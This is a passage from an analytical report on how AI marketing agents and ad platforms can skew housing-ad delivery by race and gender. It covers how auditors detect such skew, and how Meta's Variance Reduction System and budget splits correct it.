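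*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) is closer to the problem of the Spanish-language ad. It aims to give every party at least a set fraction of the reward from that party's own best option. One method tries all the options equally for a while and then commits to a plan. The proof limits the total shortfall over T rounds to roughly T^(2/3). A run 1,000 times longer has a limit about 100 times higher, so the limit per round falls to about a tenth. This guarantee holds only when T is large enough, and a campaign for forty apartments may end before it offers much protection.

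*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) suggests that strict fairness may be unachievable in a short campaign. The analysis treats each round as a different person and gives the worst-off people more weight as a parameter, p, becomes more negative. With ten options, its guarantee becomes useful after about 40 rounds when p is −2, but only after about ten million when p is −10. If only the worst-off person counts, there is no guarantee, because somebody has to receive the poor options while the algorithm tests them. These figures come from the paper's proofs, which don't rule out a better method.

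Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms pool what they learn about the same ad across groups, to reduce the burden on small groups. If Google had counted all 865 campaigns together, it could have rejected the ad everywhere at about the same time. But when groups really do differ, a platform that pools results would show everyone what the largest group prefers.

### Audiences that resemble past customers

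An agent can also use its results to find new people by giving the platform a list of everyone who booked a viewing and asking for a Lookalike Audience. If most people on the list are men, one obvious safeguard is to stop the software from considering gender when it looks for similar people.

In 2019, Facebook introduced "Special Ad Audiences" for housing, job and credit ads, which ignored age, gender, postcode and several other details in a person's profile. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made a difference. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men and women, used each list to create one audience with the ordinary tool and one with the restricted tool, and ran the same plain ad for Google's search engine to both. From an all-female list, the ordinary tool produced an audience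 that was 96.1% female, compared with 91.2% for the restricted tool. From an all-male list, both tools produced audiences that were over 95% male.

The researchers could not measure race directly, so they estimated how much each new audience overlapped with large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina. The restricted audience based on Black voters included 62% of the people Facebook could reach on the Black list and 12% of those on the white list. The figures for the ordinary tool were 61% and 16%, so ignoring the protected details had not made this audience any less skewed. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 samples from each group, the restricted tool produced slightly less skew than the ordinary one. They call the racial results only suggestive, because most people in the new audiences were on neither list.

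In a more realistic test, the researchers acted as an employer, Facebook, looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated millions of possible company email addresses, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They then sent a job ad to the resulting restricted audience, and 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

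Even if Facebook kept its promise to ignore these traits, which Sapiezynski and colleagues do not dispute, its software could still compare people's online behaviour. Enough small differences in behaviour can together act as a proxy for gender or age. Meta has since withdrawn the tool for housing ads, but the finding applies to any system that searches for people who behave like past customers.

In the experiment, an ordinary lookalike audience based on a source list with equal numbers of men and women still reached about 70% men, probably because of prices or predictions in the auction. An agent that used the people who responded as its next source list could therefore start the second round with mostly men. The experiment covered only one round, so how much the skew would grow after that is conjecture.

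### Fair advertisers, unfair results

The loop can produce an unfair result even if every advertiser behaves fairly. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this using a definition of fairness for individuals, under which an advertiser is fair if two people who are similar for its purposes have similar chances of getting its ad. A landlord might treat two people as similar if they can afford the same rent, and a furniture shop might do so if they are equally likely to buy a sofa.

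Suppose Ana and Ben would make equally good tenants, but Ana is shopping for a sofa and Ben is not. The landlord's agent bids to show the apartment ad to each of them half the time. The furniture shop bids for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20% of the time. Both advertisers are fair by this definition, but there is only one ad slot, and the shop wins whenever both bid. A person therefore sees the apartment ad with probability (1 − p)p′, where p is the chance that the shop bids and p′ is the chance that the landlord's agent bids. That is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for Ana and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for Ben, so Ana is a quarter as likely as Ben to see the apartment ad because she is shopping for a sofa.

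Dwork and Ilvento showed that under any rule for choosing which advertiser wins, some pairs of advertisers are fair separately and unfair together, so changing the rule does not solve the problem in general. Their theorem does not establish how common such cases are, but the science careers ad in Lambrecht and Tucker's earlier study looks like a real example.

One solution is to choose an advertiser at random before anyone bids, then let only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If the landlord and the shop are equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Ben each see the apartment ad 25% of the time. However, the slot is empty more often, because the chosen advertiser may not want it. In this example, the share of slots that show an ad falls from 90% to 65% for Ana and from 60% to 35% for Ben.

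A later paper, *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020), describes cases in which requiring fairness for every kind of ad at once leaves every user worse off than an arrangement that violates this requirement. The proposed alternative lets users pick the categories of ads that matter to them, such as jobs or housing, and requires fairness within each category. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) shows how to build this from two mechanisms, one that divides a user's attention among categories and another that divides each category among its advertisers.

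Learning can also hide the problem. Dwork and Ilvento imagine an employer that notices its job ad is reaching too few women and raises its bids for them until the numbers are equal. Sellers of household goods are bidding even more for new mothers, so all the extra impressions go to other women. The employer's figures show balance by gender, but new mothers still do not see the ad. An agent told to reach men and women equally could produce the same result with the apartment ad. That would also matter legally, because the Fair Housing Act protects families with children.

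### Many agents at once

Dwork and Ilvento's proof shows that checking each agent separately cannot guarantee a fair result overall. The effect of hundreds of agents adjusting their budgets at the same time is harder to predict.

Their mistakes would probably not cancel out. If 100 landlords' agents used the one-week trial described above, about 36 would drop their Spanish ads and 13 their English ones. A Spanish speaker would be left with ads from 64 landlords and an English speaker with ads from 87, even though no landlord had intended this and all the ads worked equally well. If the agents shared their data, they would have 5,000 clicks on the Spanish ads and would almost certainly see some bookings. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* studies this sort of coordinated testing, with the aim of protecting the group that does worst. But agents that share data also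 share any error in it, so a fault in how one supplier counts bookings could make all 100 landlords drop the same group.

Competition might also slow the loop. If many agents move their money to English speakers, those clicks become more expensive and Spanish ones cheaper, until some agents move back. This is conjecture, and it assumes that agents respond to prices in a regular way, whereas one built on a language model may respond differently each time it is given a table of results. The correction also depends on agents continuing to spend something on both groups, because an agent that has dropped its Spanish ad may never detect that Spanish clicks have become cheaper.

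## Detecting skew in a campaign run by an agent

Meta's reports break down an ad's viewers by age and gender but not by race, so they would not show that an agent had spent a month shifting the ad budget away from Black residents. An auditor has to estimate viewers' race some other way, and errors in the estimate make skew harder to detect.

### Estimating who saw the ad

A few US states, including North Carolina, publish the race of registered voters, and most audits have relied on these records. As in the housing and college studies, the auditor builds an audience of Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, so that Meta's count of viewers by region is also a count by race.

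Some viewers are outside their expected region because they have moved or are travelling. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, about 10% of delivery fell outside the expected regions, and the researchers could not assign those viewers a race. The share was similar for every ad, so excluding these viewers probably did not distort the comparisons.

The method depends on a report that Meta can change. The published audits used Nielsen's television regions, called Designated Market Areas. On 22 June 2026 Meta replaced them with a rival set, Comscore Markets, according to Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026). Social Media Today reports that both sets divide the country into 210 areas based on local television markets. The method should therefore still work once auditors have sorted their voters by the new boundaries.

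The apartment campaign has a more basic problem, which is that a 15-mile radius will usually lie inside a single television market. Nearly every viewer would be in the same region, so an auditor couldn't use region to infer race. The auditor would have to run a copy of the ad on a specially built audience of North Carolina voters spread across several regions. That would show how Meta delivers the copy to those voters, which may differ from how it delivers the original ad.

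Where voter records do not list race, the auditor can estimate it from a person's surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose that 30% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 of every 100,000 white Americans. The calculation multiplies the two figures for each group:

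Black: 30 × 20 = 600
White: 70 × 5 = 350
Chance that the person is Black: 600 / (600 + 350) = 63%

The surname alone suggested a white person, but adding the address made it more likely than not that the person is Black. The auditor then has to choose a cut-off. A 50% cut-off puts this person on the list of Black people, with a 37% chance that the label is wrong, while a 70% cut-off leaves the person out. BISG only replaces the race column in the voter file, so an auditor on Meta still has to link race to region to find out who saw the ad.

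*Targeted Ads and/as Racial Discrimination* (2021) proposes using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race. This is simpler because it needs no names, but cruder because most areas have residents of more than one race.

An auditor checking for gender skew can use the platform's own gender labels. Meta takes its labels from what users enter in their profiles. Google bases its labels partly on users' settings and partly on their browsing, and leaves some people unlabelled. Corpus and Koenecke note that platforms do not publish the accuracy of their labels and that outside checks have reached conflicting results. Advertisers can also buy labels from data brokers, but Corpus and Koenecke cite research that found these less accurate than a coin flip.

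### How wrong labels hide skew

Suppose a platform labels 10% of women as men and 10% of men as women. If the true share of women in an audience is s, the labels will show:

measured share = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8 × s

If gender labels are wrong for 10% of women and 10% of men, an audience that is 60% women appears to be 58% women, while one that is 50% women still appears to be 50%. The true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to eight. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e₁ − e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates for the two groups. Labels assigned by coin flip have error rates of 50% for each group, which reduces any gap to zero, and labels worse than a coin flip would reverse it.

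Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, examined how such errors affect audits that run paired ads. They applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record, with a cut-off of 50%, which Meta also uses in its Variance Reduction System. Of the people BISG labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

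By their formulas, errors this large would shrink a true gap of five points to a measured gap of about 1.7. If each ad reached around 2,000 people, the true gap would have a Z score of 3.1, well above the usual threshold, but the measured gap would have a Z score of only 1.1 and could be mistaken for chance. In their simulations, when about 650 people saw each ad, true gaps of roughly 4 to 13 points went undetected with BISG. Larger audiences and stricter cut-offs both helped. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduced the share of people labelled Black who were in fact white from 47% to 38%. But a stricter cut-off also excludes everyone whose name and address are ambiguous, so the remaining sample is smaller and perhaps less typical.

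Imana and colleagues also proved that, in their model, errors in labelling race can hide skew but cannot create it. If the platform treats Black and white people alike, the mislabelled people affect both ads equally and the expected difference stays at zero. The proof assumes that delivery depends on people's true race, or on behaviour that closely tracks it. But BISG is more likely to wrongly label white people as Black if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and software that responds to neighbourhood may treat them much as it treats their neighbours. The measured gap could then be larger than the true racial one. The researchers leave this to future work, though they cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes exaggerated a disparity.

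Imana and colleagues also propose a correction. The auditor uses the known error rates to estimate how many mislabelled people saw each ad, adjusts the counts, and runs the usual significance test on the adjusted figures. This estimates the size of the gap better but probably overstates its certainty, because the adjustment magnifies chance differences along with real ones and the usual standard error formula doesn't account for this. A rough calculation with the paper's own error rates suggests that two ads with no skew would show a significant gap more than one time in five, instead of one in twenty. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method models only the expected error and not its variance, and they have tested it only in simulations. A cautious auditor would use the uncorrected figures to decide whether there is a gap and the corrected ones to judge its size.

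### How many viewers a test needs

Suppose the agent runs two versions of the apartment ad to the same audience, and 1,500 people see each. Women make up 780 viewers of the first (52%) and 705 of the second (47%). The formula from the job-ad audits gives a standard error of 1.83 percentage points, so Z is 5 / 1.83, or about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 1.4 to 8.6 points. If the labels were wrong 10% of the time, the measured gap would shrink to four points and Z to 2.2.

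Detecting a smaller gap takes far more viewers. Auditors usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. At the 5% significance level, and with each group making up about half the audience, the number of viewers needed for each ad is roughly 3.92 divided by the square of the measured gap. A gap of two percentage points (0.02) therefore takes about 9,800 viewers per ad, if the labels are accurate.

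| True gap | Accurate labels | Labels wrong 10% of the time | BISG with the North Carolina errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 610 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 2,500 | 12,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 15,300 | 78,500 |

In their audit of college ads, Imana and colleagues spent $50 on each ad, and each reached at least 1,500 people. At that price, reaching 9,800 viewers would cost about $330 per ad, which a researcher can afford. With BISG labels, it would cost about $2,600.

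These figures count people. An auditor who counts impressions instead will overstate the significance of a gap, because the test assumes that observations are independent, and five showings to the same woman provide no more information about the make-up of the audience than one. Suppose 300 people see each version five times. Using the 1,500 impressions per version, a gap of five points again has a Z of 2.7, but the correct figure, using 300 people per version, is 1.2. Even if there were no skew, the test on these impressions would show a significant gap about 38% of the time.

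Reach solves this problem for a single ad, but if the reach of several versions is added up, a person who saw three of them is counted three times. Ali and colleagues could add up reach across copies of an ad because they showed each copy to a separate audience. A test that compares a pair of ads is also slightly weaker when some people see both, so Imana and colleagues used large audiences to keep that overlap small. Meta can break results down by how often people saw an ad, but since August 2026 some accounts have had to enable this breakdown before using it.

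An agent that produces many variants also makes false positives more likely. If it writes 200 variants and an auditor compares each with the same neutral ad at the 5% level, about 10 will appear skewed even if none of them is. Ali and colleagues guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 tests, Z would have to exceed 3.66 instead of 1.96, and detecting a five-point gap would take about 4,100 viewers per variant. The campaign would need more than 800,000 viewers in a circle where only 300,000 adults are eligible to see the ad. Holm's method, which Imana and colleagues used for the college ads, is somewhat less strict, but it would not reduce the required number of viewers enough.

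It makes more sense to run fewer tests. Before the launch, the auditor could decide to run a single test that compares all the variants showing a person with all those showing only rooms. The auditor should also fix the number of viewers in advance, because an agent that checks ten times during a campaign, and raises an alarm as soon as Z passes 1.96, will do so in about 19% of campaigns that have no skew.

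### Finding where the skew came from

An auditor cannot tell from a significant gap alone whether the agent or the platform caused it. An even audience does not rule out a skewed choice by the agent, because Meta's Variance Reduction System may mask it. The auditor can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral replacement | One of the agent's choices | The platform and all other settings | Tried on ads made by people |
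| Change of objective | Sales or clicks become reach | The ad and who is eligible | Tried on plain test ads |
| Cue swap | One demographic detail in the brief | The rest of the brief and the agent's tools | Tried on language models outside live advertising |
| Change log | Nothing, as this is a record | Not applicable | Proposal |

An auditor can test one of the agent's choices by replacing it with a neutral one. If the agent has added a picture of smiling tenants, the auditor runs the agent's ad beside a copy that shows only the building, with the same audience, budget and starting time. Any difference beyond chance in who sees the two ads comes from the picture and Meta's response to it. The auditor can then restore the picture and replace the headline. To test the agent's choice of audience, the auditor would run one plain ad both to that audience and to everyone eligible, much as Sapiezynski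 and colleagues did with Facebook's audience tools.

The experiments in which Ali and colleagues swapped pictures and text are the closest model. Imana and colleagues also compared neutral college ads with ones in the colleges' own style, but on different samples of voters, so their estimate of how much the style added is less precise than their estimate of the gap within each pair. People made all of these ads, and using the method on an agent's choices is still a proposal, though it would be easy to carry out. The separate effects may not add up to the total, because a picture could matter a great deal when the objective is clicks and very little when the objective is reach.

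Changing a campaign's objective and measuring the skew again can help separate its causes. In the 2021 audit of job ads, most of the skew disappeared when the researchers switched from conversions to reach. The skew that disappears comes from the platform's search for people who will respond, while the rest has other causes, such as the price of reaching each group or the automatic image analysis that Ali and colleagues detected under the Reach objective.

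Two copies of an ad with different objectives would bid against each other if they targeted the same people. Imana and colleagues faced this problem in 2025 when they ran copies of an ad that differed in a setting other than the objective. They gave each copy its own random sample of voters and repeated every comparison on three sets of samples, partly because copies with separate samples may face different rival advertisers.

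A **cue swap** is the cheapest test because it requires no advertising. The auditor gives the agent the same brief twice, changing only one detail, such as whether the example tenant is called Connor or DeShawn. The auditor records which picture, audience and starting budget the agent chooses each time. Under the approval rule that Levitan and Patel describe, the agent can propose a whole campaign without spending anything.

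*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) used the same design in a simulated hospital where AI agents allocated beds. The patients in each pair had identical symptoms and histories but differed in one trait, such as nationality or religion, or in a proxy for one, such as phone brand. A marketing audit should also include proxies, since a brief is more likely to mention a street or a language than a tenant's race. No published study seems to have tried the design on a marketing agent with a real account.

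A language model may respond differently each time, so an auditor can learn little from one pair of runs. Alexander and colleagues used 20 simulated people from each group. With 20 runs per version, an auditor could reliably detect only differences of about 44 percentage points or more in how often the agent picks a certain picture. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 390 runs per version, which would still cost much less than buying ads.

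The rest of the brief should not give the agent a good reason to respond to the changed detail. If it mentions a nearby Black church, for instance, a different plan for DeShawn is harder to interpret. Alexander and colleagues had two researchers read each scenario and guess which trait it tested. The team reviewed the 40 scenarios for which both guessed correctly and dropped 26. The brief should otherwise be the full one the agent would normally receive. Islam found larger differences between messages for men and women when the instructions included a region and a theme, although the comparison included very few messages written without those details.

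A cue swap measures what the agent does but not who sees the ads. If the agent picks different pictures for Connor and DeShawn, the auditor still has to run ads with both pictures to find out whether they reach different people.

The advertiser should keep a log of every change to an audience, a budget or a creative, with the time and the settings before and after. An agent may alter a campaign every hour, and a campaign that starts out balanced can become skewed weeks later. The researchers who ran the published delivery audits did not need such a log because their campaigns had fixed settings. Meta keeps its own history of changes, but the advertiser will also need a record of the results that the agent was looking at. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping as a clue, though a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

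The log has to cover new targeting options as the platform adds them. In October 2026 Meta began letting advertisers attach an age and gender to an individual ad, picture or video. The 2019 settlements rule out such targeting in ads for apartments, but in other campaigns a log that covered only the settings for each ad set would miss it.

With a complete log, the auditor can compare the audience before and after each change. That requires frequent data on delivery, which Ali and colleagues collected every two minutes and Imana and colleagues at least once an hour. But whatever prompted the agent to make the change may also have affected the audience, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. The auditor could get firmer evidence by replaying the decision. If the log shows that the agent dropped the Spanish ad after 50 clicks and no bookings, the auditor can give it the same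 table of results with "English" and "Spanish" swapped. If the agent now consistently keeps the English ad over many runs, it is responding to the language and not only to the results.

### Who can run the tests

The property manager is best placed to start, because the manager has the agent, its instructions and its log. Corpus and Koenecke's work with a state agency shows that an advertiser can check a live campaign for gender skew using only Google's labels, although researchers helped the agency. Checking for racial skew is much harder, because BISG needs surnames and addresses, which the manager does not have for the people who saw the ad, and a company with forty apartments is unlikely to pay for an experiment in North Carolina. The agent's maker could spread the cost by running the cue swap once on behalf of all its customers.

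Outside researchers can carry out the first three tests without an advertiser's cooperation. A researcher could connect a commercial agent to Meta, give it the manager's brief and record everything it does, but could not inspect the campaigns of real landlords. The audit of college ads stayed within Meta's terms by using only tools available to every advertiser, and the review boards of two universities approved it. Researchers who scrape data from websites may face more legal risk. *Targeted Ads and/as Racial Discrimination* describes how Sandvig and colleagues challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, to protect audits that rely on scraping.

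A regulator with the power to demand records could obtain the agent's log from the advertiser and the bids and predictions from Meta. In their 2025 paper, Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors privacy-protected access to the outputs that Meta uses to calculate an ad's total value. An auditor could then compare the estimated action rates for Black and white users directly, without buying ads or adjusting for rivals' bids. Legal authority does not guarantee such access, since the outside reviewer of Meta's Variance Reduction System receives only aggregate figures from the company. Meta's data could show that the agent replaced a photograph, but probably not which others the agent had considered or how the brief described the ideal tenant.

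### The privacy cost of inferring race

These tests assign a race to people without their consent. Imana and colleagues consider the added risk small when the data come from a public voter file and Meta returns only totals. They did not ask for consent because they could not contact the people on their lists. They also note that an inferred trait may count as personal data that requires consent under the European Union's data protection law.

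Corpus and Koenecke are more troubled by inferred labels, because people have no say in how a platform classifies them and the labels for men and women exclude anyone who is neither. They used Google's labels anyway. Without labels they could not have measured the skew, and some people would have kept hearing less about grants and other help. Using inferred labels seems the right choice for housing as well, provided the auditor collects only the data the test needs.

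A marketing agent with access to a list of residents sorted by race could use it to choose an audience, even if its only aim was cheaper clicks. The auditor should therefore work in a separate account and never give the agent the race labels. The hospital simulation had a similar rule: agents could not pass each other demographic details that the task did not require. After the test, the auditor can delete the names and keep only the counts.

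## Correcting skewed delivery and what it costs

If the apartment ad reaches too few Black residents, Meta can correct the skew by adjusting its bids, and some advertisers can correct it by splitting their budget between groups. Both methods can even out the audience, but they differ in how many people still see the ad and in who pays.

### How Meta adjusts its bids

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) depends on a label. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a developer page updated in May 2026, says that software creating a campaign must state whether the campaign belongs to a "special ad category". The categories are housing, employment, financial products and services, and political or social issues. Other campaigns carry the value "NONE". The financial category replaced a narrower one for credit in January 2025, according to Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025).

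The housing label limits targeting and turns on the VRS. While the ad runs, the system compares each group's eligible ratio with its delivery ratio. The eligible ratio is the group's share of the ad impressions that all eligible people received over the previous 30 days, and the delivery ratio is its share of this ad's impressions. Meta estimates the eligible ratio from a sample of about 6,000 eligible people. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG.

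Published accounts differ on which impressions count toward the eligible ratio. Imana and colleagues, in their 2025 study of the system, count impressions from every kind of ad. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, describes counting only those from housing ads. If Guidehouse is right, people who saw few housing ads in the past count for less in the baseline, so some of the old skew would carry over into the target.

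The gap between the two ratios is the variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum covers men and women for sex, and white, Hispanic, African American and other people for race. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, so the system would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men.

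The formula can make a large loss for a small group look minor. Suppose the eligible ratios are 50% white, 25% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, and the ad's delivery is 60%, 25%, 5% and 10%. The variance is again 10%, although African Americans have lost two-thirds of their share. Meta also calculates variance separately for sex and race. If Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the eligible ratio, an ad shown half to white women and half to Black men has zero variance for both sex and race, even though no Black woman has seen it.

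To reduce the variance, the VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by a factor that can raise or lower it. In the earlier auction, with a $10 bid and a quality score of 0.05, the apartment ad had a value of 0.25 for men and 0.20 for women, and the rival ad had a value of 0.22. Multiplying the bids for women by 1.2 would raise the apartment ad's value for them to 12 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.23, enough to win. Multiplying the bids for men by 0.8 would lower its value for them to 8 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.21, and it would lose. Either change makes the audience more even, but the second reduces the number of men who see the ad without showing it to more women.

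The software that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid predicts which would reduce the variance, using the latest variance and a list of numbers summarising the viewer. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race, but the list must carry some information about them, or the prediction would be no better than a guess. So the system uses proxies too, in this case to reduce a disparity. Meta also adds random noise to its counts to protect users' privacy. Advertisers never learn what multiplier Meta applied.

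### The settlement's targets and the reviewer

Meta agreed targets with the Justice Department for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads with a variance of no more than 10% or 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For race, among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, coverage at the 10% limit had to reach 72.2% by the end of April, 76.1% by the end of August and 81.0% by the end of December. The table gives the final targets and the results Meta reported for January to April 2024.

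| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met every target, though only narrowly for race. Guidehouse found three problems in the data, including samples of eligible people that were too small and ads that Meta had excluded from the calculation because they had more than one category label. When Guidehouse allowed for the largest possible combined effect of these problems, coverage for race at the 10% limit fell to 80.3% among ads with at least 300 impressions, 0.2 points above the target.

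Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse impression counts for each housing ad, broken down by sex and estimated race, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the counts. Guidehouse also tested parts of Meta's process on invented data for 10 million users and 10,000 ads, which led Meta to discover the fault that had made its samples too small. But Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no figures on cost, so it could not have detected whether evening out an ad's audience also made that audience smaller.

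### What the system did to live ads

Imana and colleagues paid to run two copies of the same ad, one labelled as housing and one unlabelled, so that any consistent difference between them would come from the VRS. They could not use real housing ads because Meta requires the label on those, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The housing label only subjected these ads to stricter rules.

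The six ads, each tested for race and for gender on three audiences, made 36 pairs. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with website clicks as its objective. The ads received about 1,500 impressions on average. The VRS began to take effect after a few hours.

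Without the VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested it. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender needed less correction, because the variance was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

These results depend on an estimate of the eligible ratio, which Meta does not publish. Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average delivery of all the ads that carried the housing label, about 42% Black and 45% male. This is partly circular, because an average of the corrected ads will lie close to each of them. But the researchers also checked how many people on each list Meta had matched to accounts. The matched people were 43% Black and 45% male, and this close agreement makes it very likely that the system was doing what the settlement required.

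Ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. The researchers looked more closely at the hair product ad, which tended to go to Black women without correction. In four of its six pairs, both of the groups they compared saw less of the ad with the VRS on. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal of exposure without a matching gain for the other. These results show that this can happen, but six pairs for one ad are too few to show how often it happens to real housing ads.

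Meta applies the VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily, and there it seems to have done much less. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under all three labels, on three audiences each:

| Label on the hair product ad | Share of audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The credit and employment labels left the variance above 10% every time. Meta had promised no particular targets for these ads, so it broke no commitment. But the results for this one ad suggest that employers could not rely on the system to protect job ads the way it protected housing ads.

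### Complying without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues identify three gaps that could let a platform meet the settlement's terms without showing housing ads to any more of the people who were missing out.

The terms count impressions rather than people, so showing an ad repeatedly to a few women could even out the figures for sex. Measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad, would prevent this.

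The coverage targets also count every ad above the minimum number of impressions equally, whether it had a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore leave the largest ads uncorrected and still meet the targets. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes ranges of spending and impressions. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit. The largest 19% of these political ads had 78.9% of all the impressions, so a platform that exempted exactly those ads would be correcting the delivery of only about 21% of impressions.

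Housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones, and there is no evidence that Meta chose which ads to correct in this way. Guidehouse had the impression count for every housing ad it reviewed, so it could have checked. The researchers recommend that future reviewers make this check, and that regulators set separate targets for small and large advertisers.

The third gap is levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-served group less and no group more. The settlement did not require the number of people reached to stay the same, and the hair product ad shows the result. Levelling down is hard to defend for housing ads. If 600 men and 400 women would have seen the apartment ad, cutting the men to 400 removes the disparity, but 200 men lose a chance at a home and no woman gains one. There is a case for it when the groups compete for the same few apartments,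 because the women who see the ad then face fewer male applicants. That argument would not apply to an ad for a service with room for everyone.

*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann and colleagues, 2024), cited by Imana and colleagues, found in simulations that corrections to delivery tend to level down, showing the ad less to the favoured group rather than more to the other, unless the rules prevent it. Possible safeguards are to consider only solutions that keep the total number of impressions from falling, and to have the platform bear part of the cost. The simulations used simplified models, but the experiments on Meta are consistent with their results.

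### Giving each group its own budget

A budget split replaces one campaign with several, each aimed at one group and given its own share of the money. Imana and colleagues ran four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared these with a single $20 campaign that had the VRS on and was open to everyone on the same lists. They made 36 comparisons with the same six ads.

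In the great majority of comparisons with the VRS, the split reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. This is good evidence that correcting skewed delivery need not be as expensive as it is under the VRS. It does not show that correction adds no cost, because the researchers did not compare the split with an uncorrected campaign. They also knew each voter's race and sex from public records, whereas Meta would have to rely on BISG for race and would put some people in the wrong campaign.

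The property manager could not legitimately copy this method because targeting housing ads by gender is banned. The ban is justified because the same control would let a landlord spend nothing on showing ads to women. But Meta could split the budget on the manager's behalf. It already estimates users' race for the VRS and automatically divides advertisers' budgets between audiences.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. The right share for women depends on the audience the advertiser wants and on prices:

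women's share of budget = (w × cʷ) / (w × cʷ + m × cᵐ)

Here w and m are the shares of impressions that should go to women and men, and cʷ and cᵐ are the costs of a thousand impressions to each group. If the advertiser wants an even audience and impressions to women cost 10% more, the campaigns aimed at women need about 52% of the budget.

### People with no gender label

Corpus and Koenecke tried a budget split in a real campaign, the state agency's Google Search ads for people starting small businesses. The agency could target by gender because its ads were not for housing, jobs or credit. But Google labels some users as neither male nor female, often because it has little data on them or they are not logged in. An advertiser who runs one campaign for men and one for women never reaches these people. They are more likely than others to be poor or non-binary, so leaving them out is a bad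 choice for a public service.

Google does not let advertisers target unlabelled users on their own, but an advertiser can reach them by excluding only men or only women. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns. The first pair had one campaign for women and another for men and unlabelled users. The second had one for men and another for women and unlabelled users. Only one pair ran at a time, so the campaigns would not bid against each other for the unlabelled users, and the researchers split each pair's budget equally between its two campaigns. They ran the trial for six weeks in early 2025 and compared it with the ordinary campaigns of 2024.

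The table shows men's share of the impressions that went to people with a gender label. The agency wanted 50%.

| Objective | Ordinary campaign | One gender only | One gender plus unlabelled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that including unlabelled users reduced skew while limiting the extra cost. The clicks campaign only weakly supports the claim that skew fell. Men's share fell by 0.3 points, and the 99% confidence interval runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, so the true effect could have been zero. At the scale of the ordinary campaign, the change would have shown the ad to about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 for the campaigns limited to one gender. For conversions, the campaigns limited to one gender turned a slight skew toward women into a larger one toward men. The two periods also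 fell in different seasons, which may account for some of the differences.

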